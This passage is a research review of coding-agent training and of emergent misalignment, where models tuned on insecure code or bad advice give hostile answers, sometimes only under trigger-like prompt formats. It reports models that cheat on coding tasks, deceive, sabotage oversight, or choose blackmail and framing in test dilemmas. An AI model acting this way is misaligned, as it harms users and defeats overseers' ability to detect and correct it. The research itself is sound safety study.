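The best evidence for SFT on coding agents comes from *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories. The SFT model averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks, compared with 22.8% for the base model and about 27% for two models that other teams had trained from the same base with RL. On Aider-Polyglot, which the researchers had not used when choosing their data, the SFT model scored 32.4%, the base model scored 28.9%, and both RL models scored below the base.

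The comparison was uneven because the RL models had each trained on about 4,500 tasks, mostly resolving issues, while the supervised model learned from a much larger and more varied set of trajectories by a capable teacher. It still shows that SFT can improve an agent on many benchmarks at once, and that RL does not guarantee transfer. The Parallel-SFT study also found that RL gains did not transfer between programming languages.

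Raoof and colleagues also combined the two methods on the smaller Qwen3-8B. SWE-bench scores here come from a sample of 100 problems:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| RL only | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| SFT | 23.7 | 6.7 |
| SFT, then RL on repairing bugs in repositories | 24.3 | 6.7 |
| SFT, then RL on writing single functions | 35.7 | 13.5 |

The last row is a striking case of transfer, because the RL tasks were short contest-style problems with no repository to search. In Hybrid-Gym, SFT on similar problems hardly helped. RL on them may have worked here because the model had already learned to work in a repository during its supervised stage. Single functions did best of eight sources of RL data, so their 12-point gain is probably somewhat exaggerated. RL on the repair tasks may have added so little because they came from SWE-smith, which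 the supervised stage had already used.

Two smaller pieces of evidence favour RL. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that using RL to train a model to repair code outside an agent harness also made it better at resolving issues inside one. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), renaming tools harmed agents trained with RL less than supervised ones, though both got worse.

The strength of the starting model may explain some of the disagreement. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which SFT before RL helped mainly when the base model was weak and could do harm when it was strong. The agent experiments fit this pattern. Qwen3-8B could solve almost nothing, so RL had few successes to reinforce until SFT taught it the basics. Kimi K2.7 Code was already a capable agent, and RL alone improved it.

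## Models tuned on code, tested outside code

Tuning a model on code can change how it behaves outside programming. In *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that small models reasoned better on average after tuning on conversations about code than after tuning on other conversations, although the ones they examined most closely got worse at arithmetic. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

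The insecure-code result concerns behaviour and is not evidence that coding skill transfers to other tasks. The model answers requests for opinions and advice, and graders check the answers for malice. Its answers can become malicious without any change in its abilities.

### Reasoning after tuning on conversations about code

Zhang and colleagues started with 45,742 exchanges from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 labelled 10,196 of them as being about code and 1,481 as being about mathematics. The researchers dropped the mathematics, then built three equally large datasets containing no code conversations, half code and all code. They tuned six base models on each and tested them zero-shot on twelve reasoning tasks. The table shows average accuracy:

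| Base model | No code | Half code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.7 | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.0 | 43.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 42.2 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.3 | 23.7 | 30.0 |

All six models did better when tuned on all code than on none, by 5.5 points on average. Their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because they all used the same three datasets. If the sample of general conversations was poor, every comparison would favour code.

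The gains also depended heavily on the kind of reasoning. Four of the tasks are symbolic, such as joining the first letters of several words. Four are logical, such as working out an animal's colour from facts about others of its species, and four consist of arithmetic word problems. These are the averages for two larger models:

| Tasks | Model | No code | Half code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
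| Symbolic | Llama-1 13B | 28.6 | 34.6 | 37.2 |
| Symbolic | Llama-2 13B | 38.0 | 47.4 | 53.3 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-1 13B | 31.5 | 32.7 | 27.7 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-2 13B | 45.7 | 44.8 | 40.7 |

Logical reasoning improved by about four points in one model and seven in the other, with most of the gain coming from the first half of the code data. When tuned only on code, both models did worse on every arithmetic test, by 2 to 7 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that word problems require a model to understand varied real-world requests, which general conversations teach better.

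Symbolic tasks resemble short programs, so the models might have solved them by writing code. To check this, the researchers looked at questions that a model answered correctly after code tuning but wrongly after general tuning. The correct answers contained no code in 81% of cases for Llama-1 13B and 91% for Llama-2 13B. On the symbolic tasks alone, however, Llama-1 used code in about 36% of cases.

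Some of the rest of the gain may come from declining fewer questions rather than from better reasoning. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, the model tuned on general conversations declined to name the animal's colour, citing a lack of information, while the code-tuned model gave the expected answer. In the arithmetic example, the code-tuned model reached the right answer, 25, through equations that make no sense, including x + 25 = 30 where x is 25.

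The study also has no scores for the untuned models. It shows that conversations about code were better training data than the general ones, but not how much either changed the base model's reasoning.

### The insecure-code experiment and its controls

Insecure code can work perfectly well in normal use. This invented line looks up a user in a database:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
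```

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a tuning set of 6,000 requests for Python code, with responses containing vulnerabilities. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the responses gave no warning. Code is vulnerable if, for example, it pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, because an attacker can then type a command instead of a name.

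After this tuning, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The usually cited rate of such misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers is 20%, based on eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues selected those questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. The rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%, which is a better estimate.

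Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control datasets from the original experiment:

| Tuning data | What the user asks for | What the model learns to write | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code, without a warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

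The secure control shows that tuning on code does not by itself weaken a model's good behaviour. The educational control is more informative because its responses are identical to those in the harmful set and only the requests differ, so learning to produce insecure code is not enough to cause the effect. The effect depends on the model giving insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it and doesn't know it is insecure. Betley and colleagues proposed that a helpful assistant might write flawed examples for a teacher, whereas secretly adding flaws to a user's program suggests bad intentions.

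Dubiński and colleagues later found that models tuned on the educational control data can still give misaligned answers. When they tuned GPT-4.1 on this data and placed the test questions inside a request for class materials, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never when asked normally. Models tuned on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, reached only 0.3% with the same framing. A harmless reason for the request therefore suppresses the effect on ordinary prompts, but some models still show it on prompts that resemble the training data.

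### Which models and data produce the effect

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in GPT-4o with a stricter grader. They also got it by tuning on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct code and correct advice did not produce it. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the reward favoured wrong answers. In a test closer to ordinary training, they rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

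Open models have given less consistent results. Schreiber and Goldstein tuned twelve of them, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code. They had another model score completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored in each of two training runs, for the five models with a significant difference in at least one:

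| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is far from universal, with only two of the twelve models showing it consistently. That count depends on the threshold used, though. Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base both had a larger average difference than Qwen3-235B, but they were not counted because one of their runs fell short of significance. The more reliable finding is that larger models were more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 that comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters. One small model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored about a point better after insecure tuning.

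By contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work that found the effect across model families and sizes. Differences in training data probably explain much of this disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all twelve models became significantly misaligned. This is less surprising than misalignment from code, since the test also includes questions about people's safety. Wang and colleagues likewise saw more misalignment from bad advice than from insecure code, although they attribute the difference to how they generated the advice.

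Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after 8 of 40 steps, before significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. This is further evidence that the misalignment is separate from the coding skill.

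### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A model can also answer the usual questions well and still be misaligned in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same instruction, the rate was 22.3% for a mix with only 20% insecure code.

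This qualifies the evidence that further tuning can repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues found that tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the problem, but they tested this with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 helpful examples and still got misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, ten times the rate without it. That rate is still low, and the tuning clearly removed most of the misalignment.

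Results for the model tuned to complete Django methods depended on the prompts in a similar way. In both cases, testing with only one kind of prompt would have misrepresented what tuning had changed.

### Why narrow training might spread

The leading explanation is that tuning brings out a character the model already knows from pretraining. To study GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features. They searched the 2.1 million features for those that became more active after tuning on bad data. One, which they call a "toxic persona", had a particularly strong effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Such a character also appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned reasoning models, in one case as a "bad boy persona".

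Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, which is good evidence that the features can cause misalignment. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is weaker evidence that such stories created the features, because a document can match a feature without having created it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment with four versions of the pretraining data. Emergent misalignment appeared with all four, including the one that had produced the least misalignment before tuning.

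Another possible explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment limited to one task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work arguing that general misalignment is a more stable solution and gives a lower training loss. A model could fit every insecure example by becoming malicious in general, without learning to limit this behavior to one task. If this fully explained the effect, misalignment should appear as the model learns the task, but in most of Schreiber and Goldstein's affected runs it appeared later.

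Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that tuning erodes a model's existing good behaviour, because models that started out better aligned declined more. They concede that those models may just be more sensitive to any tuning. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the normal version, which is also evidence against the idea that tuning erodes safety training in particular.

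Researchers have not settled the matter. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately tuned models develop similar internal directions for misalignment, though different components may produce them. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice makes them recommend harmful things directly. A single "evil" character would not obviously explain that difference. The same paper adds that supporters of each account used different models and data, so no one can yet test the explanations against each other.

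### Training meant to improve behaviour

A few thousand bad examples can have broad effects on a model's behavior, but good examples do not always do the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will affect its models' alignment.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe one kind of training at Anthropic that stayed narrow and another that spread. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They then tuned it on different data:

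| Further training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in near-copies of the test helped surprisingly little until the responses also gave reasons. Training on advice conversations worked as well as training on the largest dataset, with about 1/28 of the data, even though the person faces the dilemma in these conversations and the AI only talks. In separate, broader audits of the models' behaviour, training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misalignment, and the model tuned on advice did best.

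Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. This fits the educational control in the insecure-code experiment, where the apparent reason for an action also mattered more than the action. But their comparison changed more than the reasons, because Claude also rewrote each response in the advice data to match Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the responses in several ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work.
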